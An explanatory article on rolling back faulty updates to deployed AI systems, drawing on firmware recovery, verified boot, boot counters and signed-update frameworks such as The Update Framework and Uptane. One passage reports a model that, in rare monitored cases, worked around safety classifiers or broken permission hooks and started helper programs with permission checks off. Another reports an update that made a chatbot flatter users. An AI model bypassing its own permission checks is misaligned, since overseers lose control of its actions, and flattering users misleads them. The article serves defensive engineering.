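# Rolling back unsafe updates to deployed AI models and keeping a trusted fallback

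## What an update to a deployed AI system changes

A deployed AI model is one that people or other programs already use. Its operator keeps updating it to add abilities, cut costs or remove dangerous behaviour. Some updates make the system worse, and the operator then needs a way to return to a version that works. Makers of phones, cars and servers have faced the same problem for decades and have well-tested methods for it. But an AI model damaged by an update usually keeps running and writing fluent answers, so the fault can go unnoticed for days or weeks.

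### The parts of a release

Consider a hypothetical medication-information assistant that a pharmacy chain runs on its website. A customer asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and the assistant looks the medicine up in a database and replies in a few sentences. The customer sees one product with one name. Behind it stands a release, which means everything that the chain deploys together:

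- the weights, the learned numbers (often many billions) that determine how the model responds;
- any adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the model's behaviour;
- the system prompt, a standing text of instructions that the model receives ahead of every customer's question;
- the safety classifiers, separate models that screen questions or answers and block some of them;
- the tool permissions, which fix what databases the assistant may read and what actions it may take;
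- the serving software, which runs the model on its hardware, shares out requests among servers and picks each word from the probabilities that the model computes.

A change to any of these can alter the system's answers while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products that have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. The card also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An operator who restores old weights without the prompt and classifiers that went with them may therefore end up with a system less safe than the one customers used before the update.

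A release can depend on a second model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the earlier Fable 5 passes certain risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Retiring Opus 4.8 as obsolete would therefore change how Fable 5 behaves without changing its weights.

Changes to settings and prompts can do as much damage as a bad round of training. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the assistant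 forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers, and the quality of the code fell. The software developer Simon Willison also wrote that the models were not to blame, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026). Someone tracking only the model's name would have missed the updates on March 4 and March 26.

Faults in the serving software are even harder to see from outside. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a few weeks when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but after a routine change in how the company balanced its traffic, it reached 16 percent in the worst hour. A separate misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. New code for choosing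 words also exposed a bug in the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) that sometimes excluded the most probable next word.

Tool permissions matter most when a model can act as well as talk. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, the pieces of code that decide whether it may take an action. These cases, together with a few in which the model started helper programs with permission checks off, made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs. In the pharmacy, the equivalent would be an assistant that is allowed to read the medicines database and, after a careless edit to its permissions, is also allowed to write to it.

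### Checkpoints, fine-tunes and patches

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and engineers save copies of them, known as checkpoints, along the way. Anthropic calls these snapshots, and according to its system card, the published test results come from the final ones unless otherwise specified. A test result applies to the checkpoint that was tested, and another checkpoint from the same training run may behave differently.

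A fine-tune is further training of an existing model, or the resulting model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes one for ChatGPT. Engineers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it on examples of ideal responses. Then the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each signal counts shapes the model's behaviour. Because this process can change any of the weights, a fine-tune meant to make the tone friendlier may also change what the pharmacy's assistant tells people about doses.

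An adapter adds to the original weights without changing them. In low-rank adaptation, a common method, the software uses W + BA in place of a large table of weights W, where B and A are two thin tables produced by training. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 (the width of the thin tables) holds 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. If the software has kept the adapter separate, removing it restores the original model exactly. The same adapter may have a completely different effect on other weights, because training fitted it to W.

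A safety patch is any change that removes a known dangerous behaviour. It may be a fine-tune, an adapter, a line in the system prompt or a new classifier.

### Hashes and signatures

Before installing any of this, the pharmacy needs to check that its servers have received the right files. A server can check the weights by computing their hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with the value that the maker published. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

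But an attacker who can replace the file on a download site can probably replace the hash beside it. A digital signature lets users detect the replacement. The maker uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce a valid one without the private key. In practice the maker signs a manifest, which lists every file in the release with its hash, so one signature covers them all.

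Governments have begun to ask for such lists. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published voluntary guidance on a "software bill of materials" for AI, an inventory of a system's components, including its models and each model's version and hash. For ordinary software, the 2026 revision of the recommended minimum contents, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), adds a hash for each component and the inventory author's signature. Under the G7 guidance, an update to any component counts as an update to the AI system, which fits the incidents above. However, its entry for a model's hash covers the weights and other files that belong to the model, and a hash of the weights alone would not have changed during the Claude Code episode.

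### Three ways for an update to fail

An update may fail to install. The download can stop halfway, the disk can fill up, the new weights can need more memory than the server has, or the machine can no longer start. Windows computers around the world failed to start in July 2024 after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. A release with many parts can also install incompletely, so that servers combine new weights with an old adapter, or some servers run the new release while others still run the old one.

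The update that gets installed may not be the one its maker approved. An outsider can tamper with it in transit, and an insider can bypass review. On May 14, 2025, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said the change had bypassed the normal review process, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025).

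An update can also behave badly when it is exactly what its maker approved. OpenAI reviewed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but the updated model flattered users until the company withdrew it. Anthropic had also reviewed the Claude Code prompt line.

Some incidents are hard to classify as approved or unapproved updates. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed an outdated instruction mistakenly included in the system prompt, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The instruction took effect through an update to other code upstream of the chatbot, which xAI dated to July 7 in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). If xAI's reviewers had approved that code without seeing the instruction, whether the update counted as approved would depend on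 how much of the system their approval covered.

Operators have three main checks against these failures. A signature check shows whether the files match what the holder of the private key signed. Each time the system starts, a start-up check tests whether the files are present, the weights load, and the assistant answers a fixed question within a time limit. A behavioural test grades the running assistant's answers to many questions.

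| Failure | Signature check | Start-up check | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update does not install | Detects damaged or missing files, but not a failure to start | Detects most cases | Detects a wrong mix of parts if the answers suffer |
| The update is not what its maker approved | Detects it if the signature covers the changed part and only approved releases get signed | Detects it only if it repeats the signature check | Detects it only if the change affects the tested answers |
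| The approved update behaves badly | Cannot detect it | Detects only gross faults | Detects it where the test covers the bad behaviour |

The conditions in the table matter a lot. Many operators keep the system prompt outside the signed files, where staff can edit it at any time. With that setup, a signature check would have passed on the morning of May 14. It would also have passed if the person who changed the prompt had access to the signing key. A valid signature proves that someone used the key, but it counts as proof of approval only if the maker's procedures don't allow the key to be used without approval.

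Behavioural tests have different gaps. Anthropic tested its new prompt line for several weeks and found no case that the old version handled correctly and the new one did not. After the complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations and found a 3 percent drop on one of them. The bug that kept clearing the assistant's reasoning got past code reviews, automated tests and the company's own daily use, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A test that always opens a fresh session would never have triggered it, however many questions the test included. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

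### Two meanings of rollback

When a fault does get through, the usual remedy is a rollback, a return to an earlier release. OpenAI uses the word this way in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public statement on the flattering update. In computer security, a rollback attack means tricking a system into installing or running an old version in order to exploit flaws that the maker has since fixed. The attacker doesn't need to forge anything, because the old version is genuine. Its hashes match, and its signature remains valid unless the maker has provided a way for it to expire.

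Suppose that release 40 of the medication assistant has run for eleven months and the chain's pharmacists know well how it behaves. Then one of them discovers that when a customer gives a child's weight in pounds, the assistant sometimes treats the number as kilograms. For a medicine dosed at 10 milligrams per kilogram, a child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms) should get 200 milligrams, but the assistant recommends 440 milligrams when it makes this error.

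Release 41 keeps the weights of release 40 and adds a safety patch against dangerous dosage answers. The patch has two parts: an adapter trained on corrected calculations and a classifier that blocks any dose above the limit in the database. Three weeks later the chain deploys release 42, a fine-tune with new weights. Its training includes the dosage correction and is meant to improve how the assistant explains interactions between medicines. On the second day a pharmacist notices that release 42 reassures customers who describe signs of an overdose.

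Of the releases that could take over, release 40 has by far the longest record, but it still has the dosage fault. An attacker would also choose release 40, so a server that blocks attackers from running it will block the chain's own engineers too, unless somebody has planned a way to tell them apart. Release 41 has the patch but only three weeks of use, and so far nobody has tested it as a fallback. The chain could also switch off dosage questions until it has a repaired release, but worried parents would then have to look elsewhere for an answer.

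## Starting a device from a trusted minimal image

The pharmacy chain has no plan for choosing among its three releases. Makers of phones and computers make such a plan before they ship a device, because a device that cannot start usually cannot download a repair.

On a well-designed device, a small program that is very hard to alter runs first when the power comes on. It checks the next program before starting it, and that program checks the one after. If a check fails, or the main system crashes every time it starts, the device tries an older copy. If the older copy fails too, the device starts a recovery image, a small separate system that can repair or reinstall the main one. (An image is a complete copy of a piece of software, ready to run.)

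### The root of trust and verified boot

The first program a device runs is part of its firmware, the software that makers store in its chips. No earlier program can check it, and every later check depends on it working correctly, so engineers call it a root of trust. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a public draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two ways to protect it. The maker can put it in memory that nobody can rewrite, or the device can refuse any change to it that lacks a valid signature. Permanent memory gives strong protection, but the maker can never fix a bug in the program.

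A root of trust can check updates with little more than signature-verification code and the maker's public key. Some devices store only a hash of the key. The update then includes the key itself, and the device hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash before using the key.

Verified boot extends these checks to the rest of the software. The Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot* describes a chain on Android phones that runs from a root of trust in hardware to the bootloader (the program that finds and starts the operating system), then to the boot partition, and then to the partitions that hold the system itself. Each stage hands over control only after checking that the next one is intact and comes from a trusted source. If an attacker alters the system partition, the boot partition's check fails. If the attacker also alters the boot partition to remove that check, the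 bootloader's check fails.

Older versions of Android warned the user about corrupted software but still started it. Since version 7.0, Android has blocked corrupted software from starting. Accidental damage can therefore stop a device from starting, so the same version added error correction, which can repair small amounts of corrupted data. Android also protects against rollback attacks, so a valid signature is not enough to install an old version.

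But a phone that refuses to start broken software is still a broken phone, and its owner needs a working copy from somewhere.

### Two slots for the main software

Many devices keep two copies of their main software in separate areas of storage, usually called slots A and B. Suppose a phone runs version 7 from slot A. While the owner keeps using the phone, the updater writes version 8 into slot B and checks its signature. If the signature is valid, the updater changes a marker so that the phone next starts from slot B. Regenscheid's draft gives this sequence as one acceptable way to install firmware. If the battery dies halfway through the download, the marker still points to version 7, which the updater has not touched. If version 8 arrives intact but won't start, the phone can change the marker back to slot A.

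The method takes up to twice the storage and keeps only one older version. If nobody notices a fault in version 8 for a month, the updater may by then have replaced version 7 with a version 9 that has the same fault.

The two slots also usually share the owner's settings and data. Regenscheid points out that new firmware has to remain compatible with settings written by a different version, convert them, or reset them to their defaults. Rolling back raises the same problem, but it is harder to solve because the programmers of version 7 could not know what version 8 would write. A maker who wants to rely on the old slot therefore has to test rolling back as well as updating.

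### Counting failed starts

A device with two copies needs a rule for deciding that the new one has failed. The documentation for systemd, the program that starts and supervises other programs on many Linux computers, describes a rule based on a counter. Each installed version of the kernel, the core of the operating system, has a small file that the bootloader reads. If the counter is set to three, the name of a new kernel's file ends in "+3", meaning that three tries are left. Before each attempt to start that kernel, the bootloader renames the file, lowering the number of tries left and raising the number of tries made.

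| Start | Counter before | Counter after renaming | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | +2-1 | The new kernel starts and fails |
| Second | +2-1 | +1-2 | The new kernel starts and fails |
| Third | +1-2 | +0-3 | The new kernel starts and fails |
| Fourth | +0-3 | Not renamed | The bootloader starts the next newest kernel |

If the new kernel fails three times, the older one takes over at the fourth start. The bootloader then ranks the failed kernel behind every kernel that has not used up its tries. It records each try by renaming the kernel's file before starting it, so a kernel that crashes in its first second still uses up a try. Allowing three tries instead of one protects a good kernel from rejection after a single power cut.

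If the second attempt succeeds, systemd removes the counter, which by then is "+1-2", from the end of the file's name. This marks the kernel as good. Before doing so, systemd waits for every check that the administrator has made a condition of success. One optional check passes if no service has failed. In the documentation's example, a desktop computer also has to wait until a user has logged in, opened a program and continued for another minute.

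A kernel therefore counts as started once it passes the health check, even if it has faults that the check doesn't test for. For example, a web server that starts normally but sends every visitor the wrong page would pass the check for failed services. Once systemd has removed the kernel's counter, a fault that appears on the second day does not trigger an automatic return. An administrator who discovers the fault can mark the kernel as bad with a command.

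The counter also changes only when the machine restarts, so a computer that hangs during startup stays stuck until someone or something restarts it. Administrators can configure systemd to reboot the machine when a particular service fails. Many devices also have a watchdog timer, which forces a restart unless working software keeps resetting it.

### The recovery image

Boot counting helps only while some installed version still works. If a faulty updater has damaged every copy, the device needs its recovery image. According to *Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, guidance from the chip maker Microchip, this image can be a limited version of the firmware that only starts an update to return the device to normal service.

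The trusted image is small partly because protected storage is scarce. A small system also has fewer parts that can break, and engineers can test it more thoroughly. It needs fewer updates than the main system, so there are fewer chances for an update to damage it.

The image has to be stored where the main system's updater cannot overwrite it, or one bad update could destroy both the working software and the means of repairing it. Regenscheid's draft requires that an attack on the main firmware not, by itself, make recovery impossible. It recommends protecting the recovery image, and the code that installs it, independently of the running firmware. The image can be stored on a second memory chip or in a hidden disk partition, but the partition usually gives weaker protection because software with full control of the disk may be able to write to it.

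Recovery can install a copy stored on the device or download one. Regenscheid considers local recovery the quickest in most cases, and it works without a connection, but many devices lack the space to store a copy. He recommends supporting both methods.

Yao and Zimmer (2020), in the textbook chapter *Firmware Resiliency*, call recovery "a variant of the update process" that returns the system to an old state. Recovery therefore needs the same signature checks as any update, and it can reinstall an old flaw. Regenscheid warns that if administrators choose the version to restore in advance, it may be the one an attacker has just broken into, and the device will then be attacked and recovered repeatedly. If the pharmacy chain had set its servers to recover to release 40, every recovery would bring back the dosage fault.

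### NIST's three principles

NIST published the final guidelines in May 2018 as Special Publication 800-193. Regenscheid (2018), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, covers the platform, meaning the hardware and firmware that a computer needs to start and run, and sets out mechanisms for protection, detection and recovery. AMI's *Platform Security Starts at the Root of Trust* (2021), a post by a firmware company that sells a product in this area, summarises them:

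- Protection keeps firmware and critical data intact, for instance by checking the signature of every update.
- Detection discovers when something has corrupted them or changed them from an authorised state.
- Recovery restores them to an intact state after such a discovery, or when an authorised person orders it.

The guidelines also define three grades, which AMI lists in its overview. A platform is Protected if all its critical devices meet the protection guidelines, even if it cannot fully restore damaged firmware. It is Recoverable if all of them can detect corruption and recover from it, and Resilient if they meet every guideline. A buyer who needs a fallback therefore needs more than a Protected rating. Covering all critical devices is demanding, since a computer may contain dozens of chips with their own firmware, and a failure in just one can stop the machine from starting.

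Critical data are the settings a device needs to start properly and stay secure. They are harder to protect than code because users and programs have legitimate reasons to change them. The 2017 draft notes that an attacker may make a change through the permitted route that is well-formed but wrong. The unauthorised edit to Grok's system prompt was this kind of change, because the edited prompt was still ordinary text that the model could follow.

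For damaged settings, the draft suggests trying the last known good copy, then an earlier saved copy, then a copy on a remote server, and finally the factory defaults. If the recovery code contains this order, the device doesn't have to consult settings that may be corrupt. But the draft also allows a device to count settings as "known good" because it has restarted successfully with them, which has the same weakness as a boot counter with a shallow health check.

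### Quick machine recovery in Windows

Windows has a recovery image called the Windows Recovery Environment. In November 2024, four months after the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft introduced a feature that lets this environment download repairs over the internet. The feature became generally available in July 2025, according to Microsoft's announcement, *Resilience in action for Windows devices* (Sandhu, 2025).

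Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* describes the process in five phases. The computer first detects that Windows has failed to start several times. It then starts the recovery environment, connects to a network, searches Windows Update for a repair, and downloads and applies any repair it finds. Finally, it restarts. If Windows still fails to start, the computer returns to the recovery environment and repeats the process.

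Boot counting goes back to an older version already on the disk, whereas quick machine recovery looks for a fix that Microsoft must first write. Microsoft says its engineers analyse crash data from the affected computers, look for the root cause, and then develop and validate a repair, so the first computers to fail may find nothing to download. By default the feature searches once and then offers the user the older recovery tools, but administrators can have it keep searching. According to Microsoft's *RemoteRemediation CSP*, a reference for administrators, a computer can spend at most 72 hours in the recovery environment before it tries to restart. Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows* describes the feature as a remedy for known, widespread problems, so it probably won't help a computer with a fault of its own.

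The recovery environment can connect through a wired network or Wi-Fi with an ordinary WPA or WPA2 password. A reader commenting on Sandhu's announcement pointed out that many companies require each device to authenticate itself before it joins the network, which the recovery environment usually cannot do. Microsoft leaves the feature off by default on computers that an organisation manages, so an organisation that wants this protection has to turn it on and check that the recovery environment can get online from its own offices. Microsoft provides a test mode that simulates a crash, but only for computers on a preview version of Windows.

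### How recovery images decay

People rarely use a recovery image, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until they need it. On October 14, 2025, Microsoft released a security update for Windows 11 that stopped USB keyboards and mice from working in the recovery environment, according to Microsoft's *October 14, 2025—KB5066835 (OS Builds 26200.6899 and 26100.6899)* (2025). The devices still worked in Windows itself, so a user would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The repair menus still appeared, but nobody could use a USB device to select anything in them.

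The effect may have varied between machines. PC Gamer's *Windows 11 25H2 has borked the mouse and keyboard controls* describes a tester who could still move through the menus, but with a delay of about four seconds for each input. Microsoft released a fix on October 20, according to Pureinfotech's *KB5070773 fixes USB bug on WinRE for Windows 11 25H2, 24H2* (2025). Until then, one workaround, explained in Windows Latest's *Windows 11 October 2025 Update Recovery feature* (2025), was to replace the recovery image with a copy from before the update that was known to work. This required having such a copy and a computer that could still start normally.

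Windows 10 had a worse problem that lasted longer. After another update of October 14, the recovery environment would not start at all, and Microsoft released a fix on March 3, 2026, twenty weeks later. According to Microsoft's *KB5075039* (2026), Windows offers the fix only to computers with at least 250 megabytes free in the recovery partition, so owners of other computers have to enlarge the partition first. Users can't remove the fix once it is installed, so if it were faulty, they would have to replace the whole recovery image.

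Microsoft could have avoided both faults by never updating the recovery environment, but an image that never changes becomes outdated. It may lack drivers for new hardware, it keeps any security flaws it had when it was made, and its signing certificates can expire.

This last problem affects most Windows computers. Secure Boot, their form of verified boot, relies on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. The certificate for the key that authorises changes to the lists of accepted and revoked signatures expired on June 24, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*. Others expired on June 27, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates* (2026).

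Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that a device without the replacement certificates, issued in 2023, will still start and operate normally after the old ones expire, but will gradually miss new protections for the start-up process. Petri's *Microsoft Refreshes Secure Boot Root of Trust Ahead of 2026 Certificate Expirations* reports that some older models need a firmware update from their manufacturer before they can take the new certificates.

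A device can start from a recovery image only if it accepts a certificate the image is signed under. A computer that accepts only the 2011 certificates would reject a new recovery image signed only under the 2023 certificates. If a computer's owner or maker later revokes the 2011 certificates, the computer will reject an old recovery disc that relies on them, even if the disc worked when it was stored.

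An operator can limit both kinds of decay by updating the recovery image separately from the main system and keeping the previous image until the new one has passed a test. The test has to start the image, use the keyboard, connect to the network, and install a working system, as a real repair would. Checking only that the file exists and has the right hash would have missed the USB fault.

### A minimal loader for a model server

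A server that runs an AI model could use most of these methods. Its recovery image would be a loader, a small program stored apart from the releases it starts, on storage that the normal update process cannot write to. The server's own verified boot would check the loader, which would hold the public key for approved releases. At each start, the loader would do the following:

1. Check the signature on the manifest of the selected release.
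2. Hash every file in the manifest, including adapters, system prompt and classifiers, and compare the results.
3. Lower a counter of remaining tries, start the serving software and load the weights.
4. Ask a fixed question. If an answer arrives in time, remove the counter.
5. After three failed starts, select the fallback release and begin again with its manifest.

If the fallback fails too, the loader could show a page with a pharmacist's telephone number, which needs no model at all.

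Even a small loader usually has to start a large release. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. One server needs almost two minutes to download that much over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and far longer if hundreds of servers share the connection. It would be better to keep the fallback on each server's own disk, in an area that the current release's updater has no permission to change.

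The loader's check also covers only what it reads at startup. If the serving software fetches the system prompt from a database while it runs, the operator would have to move the prompt into the signed release or have it checked at each fetch.

Even after all these steps, a model that loads can still give dangerous answers. Release 42, which gives false reassurance about overdoses, would pass every step, and the loader would remove its counter within minutes.

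The chain could replace the fixed question with a set of overdose questions and grade the answers. This would catch a model that gets most of them wrong, but could miss one that rarely fails. If a release gives a dangerous answer to one overdose question in 1,000, a random set of 200 will miss the fault with a probability of 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent.

Repeated tries make a bad release more likely to pass the graded check. A second try is sensible after a power cut, because the cause may have gone away. But a model that has given a dangerous answer restarts with the same weights, and it may pass the next time only because its output is partly random. If a bad release fails the check half the time, it has an 87.5 percent chance (1 − 0.5³) of passing at least one of three independent tries. The loader should therefore retry after a crash but reject a release at once after a dangerous answer,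 as an administrator can reject a kernel under systemd.

It then has to start something else, and signatures and hashes alone would not stop it from choosing release 40.

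## Signing and distributing an update

The signature on release 40 is still as valid as it was on the day the pharmacy chain made it. A client (the program that fetches and installs updates) therefore has to check not only that an update is authentic, but also that it is current and complete, with every part taken from the same release.

### Four signing roles

The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, deals with all three. Work on it began in 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in every popular package manager (a tool that installs software) for Linux. The updates can be files of any kind. The framework adds metadata, small signed files that describe the updates on offer, and divides the signing among four roles with separate keys:

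- The root role signs the list of keys that clients should trust for every role, including root itself.
- The targets role signs the list of files on offer, with the size and hash of each. It can delegate part of this work, for instance by letting a safety team sign its own list of classifiers.
- The snapshot role signs a record of the current version number of every targets list.
- The timestamp role signs a short statement that gives the version number of the latest snapshot and usually its hash.

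Every metadata file has a version number and an expiry date. The specification recommends storing the keys for the first three roles offline. An automated process renews the timestamp so often that its key has to stay on a connected server.

### The client's checks

Each client comes with a trusted copy of the root metadata. When it looks for an update, it works through the files in a fixed order and stops with an error if a check fails:

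1. **Root.** If the client has version 5, it asks for version 6. It accepts that file only if enough of the keys listed in version 5, and enough of those listed in version 6, have signed it. It repeats this until it finds no newer version, and then checks that the last one has not expired.
2. **Timestamp.** The client checks the signature against the keys in the root file. It rejects a timestamp with a lower version number than the one it stored last time, or one that points to an older snapshot. If the number is unchanged, there is nothing new and the client stops without an error. Otherwise it checks the expiry date.
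3. **Snapshot.** The version number, and the hash if there is one, must match the timestamp. The client then checks the signature, confirms that no targets list has gone back to a lower number or disappeared, and checks the expiry date.
4. **Targets.** The version number of the list, and its hash if there is one, must match the snapshot. The client also checks the signature and the expiry date.
5. **The update itself.** The client downloads no more bytes than the targets list allows and compares the file's hash with the listed one. Only then does it release the file for installation.

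Most visits end at step 2. The timestamp is a tiny file, so a server can ask for it every few minutes.

### What each check stops

In a rollback attack, someone who controls the network connection offers the client old metadata that lists release 40. The timestamp has a lower version number than the one the client has stored, so the client rejects it at step 2. A newly installed server has no stored version numbers, so only the expiry dates protect it until it completes its first update.

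The staff can still roll back a release deliberately, because the client compares the version numbers of the metadata, not those of the releases. If targets list 57 offers release 42, the staff can sign list 58 that offers the files of release 41 again. Clients accept it because 58 is higher than 57, and an attacker without the keys cannot make such a list. The staff could also list release 40 by mistake. To prevent that, the servers need a minimum allowed version, which is the lowest security version they will run.

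A freeze attack keeps a client on an old release. The attacker keeps sending the same valid metadata, so a client on release 40 gets no notice of release 41. Rollback checks don't detect this because no version number decreases. When the timestamp expires, the client reports a possible attack. If each timestamp is valid for two days, the attack can go undetected for at most two days.

The client still cannot get the update, since anyone who controls its connection can block downloads. The framework leaves the response to the operator. If the pharmacy's servers shut down when metadata expires, an attacker can disable the assistant by blocking a connection, but if the servers keep running, so does the assistant with the dosage fault. Expiry checks also depend on the server's clock, so an attacker who can set it back can make expired metadata look valid.

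In a mix-and-match attack, the client receives genuine files that were never available together. For example, the attacker might send this month's list from the team that trains the weights with last month's list from the safety team. The snapshot records the current version number of each list, so the client rejects the old one at step 4.

A fast-forward attack uses the rollback check to block legitimate updates. An attacker who has stolen the timestamp and snapshot keys signs metadata with an enormous version number, say four billion, and clients store it. When the chain regains control and publishes version 58, its clients reject the file as a rollback. Step 1 fixes this by having clients delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files, which contain the inflated numbers, once a new root file replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys.

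### Thresholds and stolen keys

A role can have several keys and a threshold, the number of keys that must sign before clients accept a file. Suppose a role has three keys and a threshold of two, and a thief has a 1 percent chance of obtaining each key in a given year. The chance of obtaining at least two is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. If one key is lost, the other two can still sign. But the calculation assumes the thefts are independent, which they won't be if all three keys are in the same safe.

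The damage from stolen keys depends on which role they belong to. The table covers cases where the thief has enough keys to meet each threshold and can also intercept the client's traffic or control the download server.

| Stolen keys | What the thief can do | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide updates until the current snapshot expires | The root role replaces the key |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Also combine genuine lists from different dates, or inflate version numbers | The root role replaces the keys, and clients delete the stored files |
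| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install any file | The root role replaces the keys, but affected machines need separate repair |
| Root | Replace the keys of every role | The maker has to deliver a new root file by some other route |

A snapshot may omit the hashes of the targets lists to save space. An attacker who steals only the targets keys can then deceive clients that have not yet fetched the current list, because a forged list can reuse the current list's version number.

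To replace a root key, the maker signs the new root file with both old and new keys. If the old file has a threshold of two and the new one a threshold of three, the new file needs two signatures from the old keys and three from the new. A server that has been offline for a year can then download each root file it missed and verify it with the keys in the previous file.

Replacing a stolen key doesn't help a client that never receives the new root file. An attacker who controls the download server can withhold it, and the client will trust the stolen key until its current root file expires. A shorter expiry period limits this exposure, but the people who hold the offline keys then have to meet and sign more often. If an attacker steals enough root keys to reach the signing threshold, the specification advises assuming that the affected machines already contain malware and describes safe recovery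 as nearly impossible.

### Two repositories for vehicles

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, which run software from different suppliers. Uptane, a standard for updating vehicle software, adapts the four roles to cars. The manufacturer runs all four roles in each of two separate repositories (servers that hold software or metadata).

The Image repository holds the software images and their metadata. People control it, and it changes fairly rarely. The Director repository is mostly automated. It has a database of every car and its control units, and receives a signed report of the software each unit is running. It uses these to work out which images a particular car needs, given dependencies and conflicts, and signs instructions for that car. Because it signs on demand, its keys have to be online, where they are easier to steal.

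The car's main unit, the Primary, checks the metadata from both repositories and accepts an image only if both give the same length and hashes. An attacker who steals only the Director's keys therefore cannot make the Primary accept new software, but could try to make the car install an old image or one made for different hardware. To limit this, Uptane recommends that both repositories list a release counter and the compatible hardware for each image. Units reject an image whose counter is lower than the last image's, so a manufacturer that wants to return to old software has to release it again under a higher counter.

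Two weaknesses remain. Control units with little computing power may check only the Director's list of images and rely on the Primary for the comparison with the Image repository. An attacker who controls both the Director and the Primary could install anything on those units. Uptane also warns that a mix-and-match attack can succeed with valid images if some are incompatible with each other. The Director is responsible for choosing compatible images, so an attacker who takes it over can choose an incompatible combination.

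### One manifest for small devices

A door lock or a temperature sensor may have too little memory to handle so much metadata. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called SUIT for such devices. Its approach puts the information a device needs into one signed manifest. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022), also known as RFC 9124, lists the manifest's required contents but does not define its file format. According to the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*, the format was still awaiting publication in early September 2026.

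Every manifest gives the new firmware's size, hash and type, and where to store it. It should also identify the device's maker and class, so that a lock does not install firmware for a sensor. If the update is a delta, the manifest includes the hash of the version it applies to.

Each manifest has a sequence number to protect against rollback attacks. The number rises with each new manifest, and the device rejects any manifest whose number is lower than that of a manifest it already holds. Makers may use the date and time as the number, which lets several teams issue manifests without sharing a counter, but devices must treat it only as a number. As with The Update Framework, a maker can return to old firmware by signing a new manifest that has a higher number and points to that firmware.

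The sequence number does not fully protect a device that has been offline. Suppose a lock holds manifest 10, the current one is 20, and the firmware in manifest 14 has a known flaw. An attacker can send manifest 14, and the lock will accept it because it is newer than its own. An expiry date prevents this if the device has a reliable clock. If it doesn't, Moran and colleagues suggest showing the user the expiry date and asking for confirmation. If the user is the attacker, the device has to get the time from a trusted server instead. They also advise giving the last firmware for an abandoned product no expiry date, so that its owners can reinstall it later.

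### One signature for many weight files

A large model usually comes as dozens of files. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced a standard way to sign them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that puts one signature on a manifest of the model's files. These can include weights, settings, datasets and the tokenizer, which divides text into the units the model processes. The program stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.

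Suppose the weights of the 140-gigabyte model from the previous section are split into 28 files of 5 gigabytes each. SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash for each file, so the hashes for all 28 files total 896 bytes. The verifier still has to read all 140 gigabytes, but it can hash several files at once and checks only one signature.

Signers can use their own keys, company certificates or Sigstore, a service that replaces long-lived keys with a login. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for the signer's account and records the signature in a public log. The verifier has to specify whose signature it expects, since anyone with an account can produce a valid one. An attacker who takes over the expected signer's account can still sign as that person.

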